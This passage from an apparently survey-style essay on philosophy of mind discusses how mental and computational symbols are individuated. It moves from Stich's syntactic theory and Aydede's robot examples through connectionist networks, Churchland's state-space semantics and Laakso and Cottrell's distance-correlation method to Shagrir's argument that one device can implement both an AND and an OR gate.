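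Fat syntax extends only as far as the sense organs and muscles, not into the environment, and Stich holds that physically identical organisms always share it. He also uses it to argue against Fodor's narrow content, which he thinks groups too many states together. A quick logician and a muddled reasoner may share a belief, and therefore its narrow content, but draw different conclusions from it. Their states differ even in skinny syntax. Stich counts this in favour of syntax because he thinks a computational psychology needs the finer distinctions. But a standard this fine will also tend to separate one person's symbols from everyone else's.

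Aydede shows how to define a causal role exactly, using a method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. We write down the rules that mention K, replace K with a variable, and say that something in the system satisfies them. For robot A, this gives:

```
There is an x such that:
1. if a push at door n fails, the robot writes x(n)
2. if x(n) is in memory and the route uses door n,
   the robot plans a detour
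3. if a push at door n succeeds, the robot erases x(n)
```

The definition identifies Robot A's K as whatever state takes the place of x. It doesn't mention the letter K or require the state to have parts the way a sentence does. Aydede concludes that Stich's theory does not require sentences in the head, as Stich himself had acknowledged, even though he called it syntactic.

Robot B's symbol fits this description too, because B follows all three rules. But if we start from B's program, the description has a fourth clause, about the key, which A's symbol does not satisfy. We can use Ramsey's method to define a role once we have a list of rules, but not to decide which rules belong on the list.

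Stich proposed in 1983 that a state belongs to a sentence type if it satisfies a substantial number of the theory's generalizations, but he did not specify which ones or how many. If three rules out of four are enough, A and B have the same symbol. But suppose a third robot, C, follows the three shared rules and sends for a carpenter instead of asking for a key. B and C also share three rules, so their symbols match by the same count, although a programmer would probably say that K means "locked" in B and "jammed" in C. Aydede makes this objection with the concepts "gay" and "lesbian", which play similar roles in people's thinking and may differ in only a few inferences. Anyone who wants to match A with B but separate B from C must explain why a difference of one rule matters only in the second case.

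### General rules and specific ones

The rules for K mention a particular symbol, but Stich's main examples of psychological laws do not. One of them is the syntactic version of the inference from "P → Q" and "P" to "Q", which holds whatever P and Q are. Aydede argues that laws as general as this cannot distinguish one symbol from another. A person who has the sentence "Fido barks" can infer any sentence from it, given a suitable "if" sentence, and the same is true of "Snow is white". The general laws therefore determine at most the logical form of a sentence.

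A theory that types symbols by their role also needs specific laws, such as one leading from "x is a cow" to "x is an animal". Aydede thinks this undermines Stich's use of Mrs T, who kept repeating that McKinley was assassinated after she had forgotten what an assassination was. To identify her remaining sentence, the theorist needs a law about assassination, such as one leading from "x was assassinated" to "x is dead". Mrs T no longer makes that inference, since she does not know whether McKinley is dead.

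Stich could reply that her sentence would still interact with the sentences she has lost if someone restored them. But if we may add any sentences we like, any sentence can lead to any other, so these interactions can't identify hers as the one about assassination. If we count only the transitions she still makes, the ones that would identify it are missing. So how the syntactic theory classifies her sentence, like how we ordinarily describe her belief, depends on what else she believes.

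Aydede doubts that there are laws connecting particular thoughts with particular stimuli or movements, which could be used to identify Mrs T's state by its links to speech and perception. Which thoughts a stimulus causes depends on what else the person believes. He cites Fodor's remark that even a ripple in water could make an observer think of a horse, if the observer knew that horses were in it. Mrs T's state still causes her to say "McKinley was assassinated", but those words would not help to match her mental sentence with that of someone who speaks another language.

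Aydede sets three requirements for the specific laws. They must hold as a matter of law and not just because of what people currently believe, give each symbol a role that no other symbol has, and apply to different people. He argues that no set of laws is likely to meet all three. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" may be lawlike, but there are too few such inferences to distinguish all our concepts. In an example Aydede quotes from the philosopher Ned Block, cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. If we replace the words with variables, the two patterns are the same.

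To tell such concepts apart, we have to add transitions that depend on ordinary beliefs, which not everyone shares. Someone today may go from "x is a star" to "x is a celestial object", but some ancient Greeks reportedly thought stars were holes in the celestial spheres. The more beliefs we add to make each role unique, the fewer people hold them all. Aydede imagines being the only person convinced that all bachelors are neurotic. If the transition from "x is a bachelor" to "x is neurotic" helped define his symbol for bachelors, nobody else would have that symbol.

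Aydede shows that Stich needs an account of which transitions count. Without one, the vagueness and dependence on other beliefs that Stich found in content reappear in syntax. Aydede doesn't prove that symbols can't be typed by role across individuals. He admits that he is unsure what makes a psychological generalization lawlike, and his case rests partly on the failure of earlier attempts to find suitable laws.

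### Every rule counts

The philosopher Susan Schneider counts all the rules instead of choosing among them. In a draft called *The Nature of Symbols in the Language of Thought*, she proposes to type symbols by their total computational role, found by applying Ramsey's method to every law that involves the symbol. Piccinini summarizes and criticizes the draft in *On Individuating LOT Symbols*, and Schneider replies to him there. She compares mental symbols with those of a programming language, where it makes little sense to say that two symbols of the same type play different causal roles in a program. By her standard, a person and their duplicate on Twin Earth also have the same symbols, even if the symbols differ in meaning.

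By this standard, robots A, B and C have three different symbols. Suppose an engineer wants to state the law that any robot with K(n) in memory will plan a detour around door n. If "K" refers to A's symbol, the law doesn't apply to B or C. She could state a separate law for each robot, but then no single law would cover all three. She could make the law about any symbol that satisfies the three shared rules, but one of those rules is that the robot plans a detour, so the law would be true by definition. She would also be back to choosing some rules and ignoring others. The problem is worse with people, since probably no two people make all the same inferences.

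Schneider answers that psychology also has broad laws, which apply to people because of what their thoughts are about. A law about the belief that a door is locked can cover two people who both hold that belief, even if they have no symbol in common. On her view, broad laws describe what a computational theory has to explain. For example, psychologists can describe the moon illusion, in which the moon looks larger near the horizon, without knowing how anyone's visual system produces it. They can then explain it by dividing the system into parts and working out what each part does. Schneider says she was defending the worst case, in which symbols depend on everything else in the mind, to show that psychology would still be possible.

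Her answer allows generalizations across individuals, but only if they are stated in terms of content. Stich could not use it, because he wanted laws that do not mention content. On her account, symbol types are also of little use for comparing people. They describe how each person's mind works, but we have to compare the contents of two minds to tell whether they are alike.

Piccinini, who was developing a mechanistic account of computation, doubts that anyone could discover a total role, since this might mean testing a system with every possible input. He suggests typing symbols instead by their primitive role, or how they affect the system's basic components. Two robots with the same kind of processor could then share symbols even if their programs differed. Schneider questions how this would apply to a brain, where she finds no clear way to individuate the states involved in general reasoning.

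### No syntax without semantics

If neither shape nor role can match symbols across individuals, content seems to be the remaining option. Aydede therefore argues that a computational psychology must type symbols by what they mean. His conclusion rules out a popular theory that a symbol's narrow causal role fixes its content, because that theory would face the same problem of choosing the rules. The content would have to come from something else, such as the symbol's relation to things in the world.

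Crane reaches a related conclusion by asking what justifies calling a causal structure syntactic. He accepts that we can describe a language's syntax without mentioning its meanings, but denies that a language of thought could have syntax without having meaning. He considers two ways Stich might try to identify syntactic states.

Stich might keep the structure of ordinary psychological explanations but leave out the content. Suppose Alf eats an egg because he believes eggs are wholesome, believes this is an egg, and wants to eat wholesome things. Stich would replace each of these states with one paired with an uninterpreted formula. Crane objects that the behaviour to be explained still involves content. A man can greet a friend by waving, saying "hi", punching him playfully on the arm or pretending to ignore him. These movements have little in common physically, and Crane thinks we group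 them together because the states that cause them share some content.

Egan's objection that syntactic theories miss many regularities in behaviour supports the same conclusion. If greetings are one of these regularities, a syntactic theory might explain each wave and punch but not that they are all greetings. Stich had acknowledged the need for new descriptions of behaviour that apply equally to a person and a replica, and he thought a suitable vocabulary might not exist yet.

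Alternatively, Stich could ignore ordinary psychology and work out the states and rules from scratch. Crane replies by comparing this to the railway network in south-east England. We could define a well-formed train as an engine with at least one carriage, treat the timetable as a set of rules, and identify the 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street by its place in the system. Each train would then have a role, but it would be absurd to say the railway had a syntax.

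The comparison shows that having a role in a system of rules is not enough to make something a symbol. It is less convincing against systems that respond to the internal structure of complex expressions. A program that takes any expression of the form "P & Q" and outputs its left-hand part does something no train does, and we can describe this without interpreting P or Q. Crane would answer that we call such a system syntactic only by analogy with languages that have meanings. To that extent the dispute is about the word "syntax", but Crane argues that Stich would face the same choice whatever word we used. If Stich wants the generalizations of ordinary psychology, he needs content to classify behaviour. If he gives them up, he has no reason to describe the mind's causal structure as anything like a language.

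Even if Crane is right, content may not be enough to tell symbols apart. "Cicero" and "Tully" refer to the same man, but they must be different symbols if a thinker can draw different conclusions from them. Schneider adds that many philosophers hope to explain meaning as a physical relation between a symbol and something in the world. If they needed the meaning to identify the symbol, their explanation would be circular.

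Aydede also argues that if a state gets its type from the whole theory, psychologists trying to discover the rules cannot use that type to refer to the state before they have the theory. The philosopher Brian Loar first identified states by the propositions people believe, then replaced the propositions with formal expressions once he had his generalizations. Aydede accepts that this argument is about constructing a theory, and that the finished theory might not mention content. The argument is also stronger for brains than for the robots, since an engineer can search a program for every line that contains K without knowing what K means.

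### Design and history

In *Individualism and the Nature of Syntactic States* (1998), Thomas Bontly proposed a standard that depends on facts outside the system's body. He argued that syntactic descriptions need some constraint, and that the most plausible constraints come from the system's function or design. Function and design depend on the system's history, so two physically identical systems might be in different syntactic states.

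This could settle which of robot B's rules count. Suppose B's programmer had added the rule about the key as a temporary test and forgotten to delete it. The rule would have no function in the finished robot, so we could leave it out of K's role, and A and B would have the same symbol. If the company had wanted B to ask for keys, the rule would count and the symbols would differ. But the two versions of B could be physically identical, so anyone who accepts this answer has to give up Stich's autonomy principle. The functions may also be hard to describe without content. The obvious description of K's function, for example, is that it records which doors are blocked.

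### Two tokens in one system

Several of these difficulties do not arise when we compare tokens within one system. Suppose robot A has both K(7) and K(9) in memory. The program treats the two occurrences of K alike because they have the same shape, so nobody has to decide which rules are essential. If even one rule applied to one symbol and not to another, they would be different symbols in A. Aydede's requirement that the specific laws apply to different people is also irrelevant here, but his point about general laws still matters. A system with no rules except those of logic would treat all its simple sentences alike, so we could tell them apart by their shapes but not by their roles.

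Stich could use this to defend part of what he says about Mrs T. If the same physical pattern made her say "McKinley was assassinated" before and during her illness, there is some reason to count it as the same sentence throughout her life. But this defense would rely on shape, which he rejected as a general standard, and it would not show that she shares the sentence with anyone else.

Comparisons within one system become harder when the system changes. Ludwig and Schneider argue that a symbol must keep its type when the thinker's other attitudes change, because otherwise psychologists could not say what effects the same thought has in different settings. In their example from Fodor, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow disrupts a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. This comparison makes sense only if the thought is the same in both cases.

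Total role can meet this requirement as long as a system's rules are separate from its beliefs. But Aydede points out that the step from "cow" to "animal" could depend either on a special rule or on a stored belief that cows are animals, together with a general rule of logic. Suppose an overnight update makes robot A ask for keys, as B does. The update could add either a rule or a stored sentence for an existing rule to act on, and the robot could behave in exactly the same way in both cases. By total role, though, K becomes a different symbol if the update adds a rule, even if the K(7) in memory is unchanged, and remains the same symbol if the update adds a sentence.

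Crane's objections also apply within one system, since one man may greet his friend in all four ways and the railway is a single network. An engineer who knew every rule in robot A could trace all of K's causes and effects, but on Crane's view she would still need to appeal to meaning to justify calling K a symbol.

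## Neural networks without symbols, 1986–2000

An engineer can ask whether robots A and B share the symbol K only after finding it in both programs, but many of the neural networks that researchers trained from the late 1980s contained no such symbols. Interest in this approach, known as connectionism, grew quickly after 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*. If human minds work like these networks, it is unclear what Fodor's or Stich's standards for mental symbols would apply to. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed identifying a network's states by their positions in a space instead. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore replied that nobody could compare positions in two different spaces without first explaining what makes two meanings the same.

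### Contents that share the same units

A trained network holds information in its activations, which change with every input, and in its weights, which stay fixed after training. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes the activations as the information the network is currently using and the weights as its long-term knowledge.

In a localist network, a single unit or a small group of units stands for each item, such as one unit for dogs and another for fur. An engineer could treat those units as symbols. In a distributed network, each content corresponds to a pattern across a whole layer, and each unit is part of many patterns. One pattern may also carry several contents at once, such as that door 7 is locked and that the aisle is dark, without any part of it standing for "locked" alone.

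This makes it hard to identify syntactic types by shape. Robot A writes the same voltages whenever it stores a K, but a network's pattern for a locked door usually varies a little with the light and the angle of the camera, so the exact pattern may never recur. Wiles and Ollila describe a network that Jeffrey Elman studied in 1989, in which tokens of the same word produced slightly different hidden patterns that lay close together. The patterns for nouns formed one large region and those for verbs another. To say that two of these patterns are of the same type, someone has to decide how large a region counts as one type.

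Computational role is no easier to apply to a distributed network. Robot A has rules for K, but the network has no separate rules for its "locked" pattern, because the same weights act on every pattern in the layer.

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) argues that philosophers had relied too much on the example of the classical computer, where the symbols are already there and a theory of content only has to explain what they mean. He proposes treating clusters of activation patterns as the vehicles of content in a connectionist network. He justifies this choice partly by the useful attributions of content it allows, so he concludes that a theory of a network's syntax has to develop alongside a theory of what its states mean.

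### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if certain distributed networks are correct models of human memory, there are no beliefs. They left open whether the networks were correct. Their conclusion goes further than Stich's 1983 claim that a scientific psychology should not use the notion of belief.

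Ramsey, Stich and Garon base their argument on a commitment they find in everyday psychology and call propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are separate states that have meanings and cause other states and behaviour. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also be present without doing anything. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and we assume that there is a fact about which he used.

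In a semantic network of the kind psychologists used to model memory in the 1970s, each proposition has its own labelled node. A modeller can therefore delete one proposition without disturbing the rest, and can check which nodes were active when the model answered a question.

Ramsey and his co-authors built a network for comparison. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on ten true propositions and six false ones, each coded as sixteen binary digits. Here are three of them:

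```
Dogs have fur      11000011 00001111   true
Cats have fur      11001100 00001111   true
Cats have gills    11001100 00000011   false
```

The first eight digits of the input encode the animal and the last eight encode the property, a simple syntax that the experimenters supplied. They trained the network by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output and adjusts that weight accordingly. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

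Ramsey and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to ask, as people ordinarily would, whether the network relied on the stored information that dogs have legs, or that cats have paws, to reach its answer about cats' legs. Many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them helps to store many propositions, so no part of the network is the stored proposition that dogs have legs.

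They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on slightly different lists, but the researchers found nothing that all these networks share when described in terms of units and weights. Psychologists would therefore have no common internal state on which to base a law about everyone who believes that dogs have fur.

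If the argument works, it also threatens Stich's own Syntactic Theory of the Mind, which requires cognitive states to be separate but not to have meanings.

### Patterns as beliefs

Several critics, including the computer scientist Garrison Cottrell, replied that Network A does contain a separate state for each proposition, because each one produces its own activation vector across the four hidden units. The input "Dogs have fur" produces the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and the belief that dogs have fur could be this vector.

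Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last much longer than patterns. Someone may have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it until today, but a network is in only one pattern at a time. The philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that the lasting belief could be the network's disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that such dispositions last, but deny that they are separate causes. The same weights underlie all of them, so nobody can say that the disposition about the train was active in an inference while the one about the hotel was not.

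This answer holds only if there is no hidden way to separate the stored propositions. The authors concede that someone might discover one, and that this would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. They compare it to the way a programmer can erase a single sentence from a computer even if its parts are scattered across the memory. Whether a trained network has separable parts must therefore be tested by experiment, and in the 2020s researchers looked for such parts in much larger networks.

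Even if we accept their answer about stored beliefs, it does not apply to the patterns themselves. While the input is present, (21, 75, 73, 12) is a definite internal state that affects the output, and we can ask whether another network is in the same state.

Other critics rejected the account of common sense. Bogdan argues that everyday psychology is a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and that it assumes no particular internal design of the mind. Stich himself came to think that the argument depended on what "folk psychology" meant. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, point out that in some uses the phrase refers to something that contains no claims and therefore cannot be false.

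### Positions in activation space

In *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989), Churchland argued that the distances between activation vectors capture similarity of meaning, a view Fodor and Lepore call state-space semantics. In a network that has learned to recognize faces, for example, the vectors for two similar faces should lie close together. Each face corresponds to a point or small region in the space of activations, and what a state represents depends on its position relative to other states.

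One of Churchland's examples was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to convert English spelling into speech sounds. They recorded the activity patterns of its hidden units and grouped the most similar ones, then grouped the groups, to form a tree. The patterns for "k" and the hard "c" were adjacent, and the tree's highest division separated vowels from consonants, although the training data had not labeled which letters were vowels.

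The proposal also fits several findings about people. People tend to agree about which things are similar, recognize a word faster just after a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others. We would expect all of this if concepts were regions in a space and similar concepts lay close together.

Stich had wanted to replace content with formal properties. Churchland uses one kind of formal property, the distances between patterns, to define content. If he is right, two states in the same position have the same meaning as well as the same form.

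### The objection from dimensions

Fodor and Lepore attacked Churchland's proposal in *Holism* (1992). Churchland says that two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space, so to compare two people's concepts, we must know when their spaces are the same. Fodor and Lepore argue that two spaces can be the same only if they have the same dimensions. Since the proposal is about meaning, the dimensions must stand for the same properties. But if we say that a dimension in one mind stands for the same property as a dimension in another, we are already saying that two mental items have the same meaning. They conclude that this is "the old semantic identity problem back again".

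One dimension in a simple face space might stand for the width of the nose. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore imagine changing that dimension to stand for the person's weight. Distances in the new space would no longer predict which faces look alike. We can tell what a state represents from its position only if we know what the axes represent.

Explaining what the dimensions represent by their positions in a further space would raise the same question about that space's dimensions. Alternatively, a dimension might stand for redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore don't object to a causal theory, but they ask why it should apply only to dimensions. If red things can give the redness dimension its meaning, dogs can give the concept of a dog its meaning directly, and the concept's position in the space isn't needed to explain what it means.

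The problem is worse for trained networks, because they may have different numbers of units, and the first unit in one need not correspond to the first unit in another. The networks in Leeds and Lyon had the same pattern of distances with their two units swapped, but in networks with more units, we could not expect individual units to match even after reordering.

### Correlating distances

Aarre Laakso and Cottrell, both at the University of California, San Diego, agreed that a state's content depends on its relations to other states. But in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), they argued that we can compare those relations without matching the dimensions of one space to those of another. They proposed that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own spaces.

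Their method has three steps. First, they give the same stimuli to networks X and Y and record the activation vector that each stimulus produces. Next, they calculate the straight-line distance between every pair of vectors within X, and do the same within Y. Finally, they correlate the two lists of distances. With the usual formula for a correlation, this gives:

```
m   = number of stimuli, which form m(m − 1)/2 pairs
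d_k = distance between the two vectors of pair k in network X
e_k = distance between the two vectors of pair k in network Y
D, E = the averages of the d_k and of the e_k

r = Σ(d_k − D)(e_k − E) / √( Σ(d_k − D)² × Σ(e_k − E)² )
```

The result is 1 if the distances in the two networks rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they have no linear relation. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points in one network doesn't change the result, because the distances between the points stay the same. Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change it either.

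Suppose that a third delivery robot has three hidden units, with the vectors (0, 0, 6) for locked, (0, 2, 6) for jammed and (0, 0, 0) for open. The distances between these vectors are 2, 6 and 6.32, twice those in the Leeds network, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1 even though the Leeds network has two dimensions and this one has three. If a fourth robot placed "locked" halfway between "jammed" and "open", its distances would be in the ratio 1:1:2, and their correlation with the Leeds distances would be about 0.56.

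### Four ways to encode a colour

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted colours. They used 627 colour samples from a database, each with measurements of the light at different wavelengths, and reduced each sample's measurements to 12 numbers. Every network had five output units, one each for red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

The authors encoded the samples in four ways, which they compare to the sensory systems of different species:

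- The real encoding used 12 input units, each with a value between 0 and 1 for the measurement at one wavelength.
- The binary encoding wrote each of the 12 measurements as an eight-digit binary number, which required 96 input units.
- The Gaussian encoding used five units for each measurement. Each unit had its own preferred value and was more active the closer the measurement was to it.
- The sequential encoding ignored the measurements. It numbered the samples from 001 to 627 and gave each digit its own unit, so that sample 345 became (0.3, 0.4, 0.5).

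The sequential encoding could work because the database listed the samples by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on. A network could learn which ranges of numbers belonged to which colour without any information about light.

For each encoding, the authors trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They used 523 samples for training and the other 104 to decide when to stop. They then recorded each network's hidden patterns for all 627 samples, calculated the 196,251 distances between pairs of patterns, and compared every network with every other.

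Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations between networks with the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, while networks with the sequential encoding correlated somewhat less well with the rest. In trees of the hidden patterns, the colours grouped in much the way that people group them.

### Different numbers of hidden units

The first experiment did not test whether the method could compare spaces with different dimensions, since every hidden layer had three units. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number from one to ten. They used all 61 of the original measurements for the real encoding, a variation on the sequential encoding, and shorter training. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these average correlations:

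| Comparison | Real encoding | Sequential encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Between hidden layers of different sizes, from 3 to 10 units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Between ten networks with 5 hidden units each | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Between hidden layers of 3 to 10 units and the inputs | 0.232 | 0.333 |

Networks with different numbers of hidden units arranged the same samples in nearly the same way if they used the same input encoding. The correlation between networks that used the two different encodings fell to about 0.3. The authors think the shorter training is the most likely reason.

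### Inputs and labels in common

The close agreement among the real, binary and Gaussian networks is less surprising because their inputs already had similar geometry. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the three encodings to differ, but when they applied their measure to the inputs, the real and Gaussian encodings correlated at almost 1, and the binary encoding correlated at about 0.6 with both.

In the second experiment, the hidden layers' correlation with the inputs was low, so training had rearranged the samples a good deal rather than simply copying them, and in nearly the same way each time. But the networks also had the same output labels. A network that separates five colours tends to put samples of one colour close together and samples of different colours far apart. Any two networks that do this will have positively correlated distances, even if they arrange the colours differently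 in other respects.

The sequential encoding was the hardest test, because its input distances were almost unrelated to those of the other encodings. It also produced the weakest agreement, especially in the second experiment. The networks in that experiment had learned the same five categories, so networks that learn to sort things the same way do not necessarily develop similar geometries.

A defender of the distance standard could argue that the figure of 0.3 supports it. The sequential networks had never received information about light, so perhaps their states represented blocks of catalogue numbers, and the measure was right to separate them from states that represented colours. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the higher correlations in the first experiment, where the sequential networks had no information about light either.

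Colour may also be an unusually favourable case. Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of networks and found that those trained on colours developed consistent structures that matched human colour judgments. But in networks trained to recognize faces, the relations between face categories could vary from one network to another and did not always match intuitions about which faces are alike.

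The method outlasted these small networks. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) developed a closely related approach for comparing brain activity with computer models, and researchers have since devised many other measures.

### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. In their 1999 essay, Fodor and Lepore replied that it answered a different question. The dimensions in their objection were properties such as the width of a nose, while the dimensions of a network's activation space are its units. Laakso and Cottrell showed how to compare activity in networks with different numbers of units. To conclude that the networks' states have similar meanings, we need the further premise that meaning depends on distance, which Fodor and Lepore said Churchland never argued for.

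This is right about what the experiments can establish. Laakso and Cottrell took the premise from Churchland and showed that, if it is true, we can compare contents without matching dimensions. That answers the objection that such comparison is impossible, but a high correlation is not evidence for the premise.

Fodor and Lepore also try to show that the method gives wrong results. They imagine one person who places rocks on three scales, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another person uses the same scales plus a fourth for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, but the two people hardly seem to have the same concept of a rock. This is a good objection to a theory that ignores the extra dimension. Laakso and Cottrell's measure takes it into account, because the fourth scale would change the distances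 between rocks, turtles and everything else, which would usually lower the correlation. The example does raise another problem for them, because their method doesn't specify how high the correlation must be for two people to share a concept. A single figure for the whole space also can't show whether the disagreement is about rocks or turtles.

In another of their examples, activity in a group of neurons makes an animal flee. If we put the same neurons into a larger brain, with the connections among them unchanged, the same activity may no longer cause flight, because its effect depends on which other neurons they connect to. The distance measure can't capture this because it is calculated only from the patterns in one layer, not from what later layers do with them. Two states could therefore have the same geometry but different computational roles. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a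 related warning that, in modern uses of the method, similar geometry can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms.

### Similarity and sameness

Fodor and Lepore's more general complaint is that similarity of meaning cannot replace sameness of meaning. To call two things similar, we have to say in which respect, whereas things that are the same are the same in every respect. A theory of meaning should entail that "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory that treated the two as interchangeable would give the sentence the wrong truth conditions.

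They make the same point about explanations of behaviour. If someone wants a thing and believes she can get it only by taking a certain step, we expect her to take that step. The prediction works only if the thing she wants is the thing her belief is about. A woman who wants a diamond will not necessarily buy a zircon, however similar the two are. Stich would have agreed that similarity is a poor basis for psychological laws, since he had rejected belief partly because belief reports depend on similarity.

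However, this argument applies more strongly within one mind than between two. The woman's desire and her belief must concern the same thing, but the prediction doesn't require her concept of a diamond to be exactly the same as anyone else's. Churchland could therefore require the same concept within a person but only similar concepts between people. He would still need to say what makes two slightly different patterns in one network count as the same, and so would again face the problem of how large a region to count as one type.

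Laakso and Cottrell's own procedure also relies on a kind of sameness. To compare distances, they must pair each vector in one network with a vector in the other, and they do this by matching the stimuli that produced them. Sample 345 is the same piece of coloured material for both networks, however each represents it, so the procedure avoids the circularity that Fodor and Lepore had predicted. But which stimulus caused a state is a fact about the state's surroundings and history, not about the geometry. If someone shuffled one network's records and threw away the catalogue numbers, every distance would remain, but the formula could not be applied without another way to pair the points.

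## Whether a computation can be identified without content, 2001–2026

Stich and Churchland disagreed about content, but both assumed that we could identify a system's formal states first and ask afterwards what, if anything, they meant. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has argued since 2001 that we sometimes can't do this. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), he holds that the same voltages in the same device can amount to two different computations, and that the content of the device's states helps determine which one it performs.

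### One device and two logic gates

Shagrir describes a device with two input channels and one output channel. It distinguishes low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts) voltages. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

Most digital circuits use only two values, 0 and 1, so an engineer who wants to put this device in one must decide how the three levels correspond to two digits. She can group low with medium and count both as 0, or group medium with high and count both as 1. Swapping the two inputs never changes the output, so six rows cover every case:

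| Input voltages | Output voltage | Low and medium as 0, high as 1 | Low as 0, medium and high as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The two right-hand columns match the truth tables of two standard logic gates:

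| Input 1 | Input 2 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The device is an AND gate on the first grouping and an OR gate on the second. Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation because the device implements both gates at once with the same voltages.

Larger circuits can have the same ambiguity. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. An XOR gate and an AND gate can add two binary digits, since XOR gives the last digit of the sum and AND gives the digit to carry. Shagrir describes a second three-level device that is an XOR gate on the first grouping and an OR gate on the second. If it shares its inputs with the original device, the pair adds them on the first grouping but acts as two OR gates on the second.

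A third device outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate on both groupings. But when both inputs are medium, the inputs and output are all 0s on one grouping and all 1s on the other. So even when we know which function a device computes, we may not know which computational state it is in.

Philosophers often discuss a simpler case from Mark Sprevak. A gate has two voltage levels, 0 and 5 volts, and outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts counts as 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts counts as 0. The two readings differ in how they label the physical states, but not in which states they treat as the same. In Shagrir's device the readings differ in both ways, which makes it a harder case for anyone who wants to identify states by form alone.

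### From two gates to content

Shagrir claims that when we classify systems by what they compute, we may count different computations of the same device in different settings. If someone uses the two-gate circuit for addition, we class it with other adders, including those built from ordinary two-level gates, but we don't if they use it for a task that needs two OR gates. Both computations use the same voltages, so the voltages cannot determine which one is relevant. Shagrir concludes that the contents of the device's states determine this, at least in part.

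Suppose the original device is part of a sensor, and its low and medium levels both represent apples while its high level represents oranges. Low and medium then count as the same value, so the device is an AND gate. If someone moves the sensor to surroundings where the medium level represents oranges, the device becomes an OR gate, although nothing inside it has changed.

Shagrir thinks that some changes of content leave the computation unchanged. If low and medium came to represent green things and high came to represent red things, the levels would still fall into the same two groups, and the device would still be an AND gate. The computation depends on which of a system's physical states share a content. On this view, Egan's visual mechanism Visua and its duplicate Twin Visua could perform the same computation even though their states represent different things, as long as those contents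 grouped their physical states in the same way. Shagrir places himself between Burge, who holds that any difference in content makes a computational difference, and Egan, who holds that none does.

The argument assumes that the system's states have contents. Shagrir says he does not deal directly with computing systems whose states have no content, and relies on a separate argument that no such systems exist.

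### Selecting a computation by function

*Computation without Representation* (Piccinini 2008) identifies computational states by their functional properties. A mechanistic explanation specifies these properties by describing what the mechanism's parts do, without mentioning what any of them mean. Piccinini accepts that a device can implement several computations and that something outside the device has to select one, but he thinks the wider mechanism can do this. That mechanism might include a keyboard and a display in a computer, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres in an animal.

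Suppose the three-level device controls a mechanical arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is low or medium. The arm responds the same way to low and medium, so we can identify the device as an AND gate without saying what its signals represent.

Shagrir replies that the same problem arises with the arm. The arm might move a little when the output is medium and a lot when it is high. The device is then an AND gate if only the large movement counts as moving, and an OR gate if both do. Considering whether the arm reaches an apple may not settle the matter either, because small movements might reach small apples, and we would then have to decide whether to group small apples with large ones. Shagrir argues that nobody has yet produced a description of the surroundings that always settles the matter without relying on content, though he does not claim to have shown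 that it is impossible.

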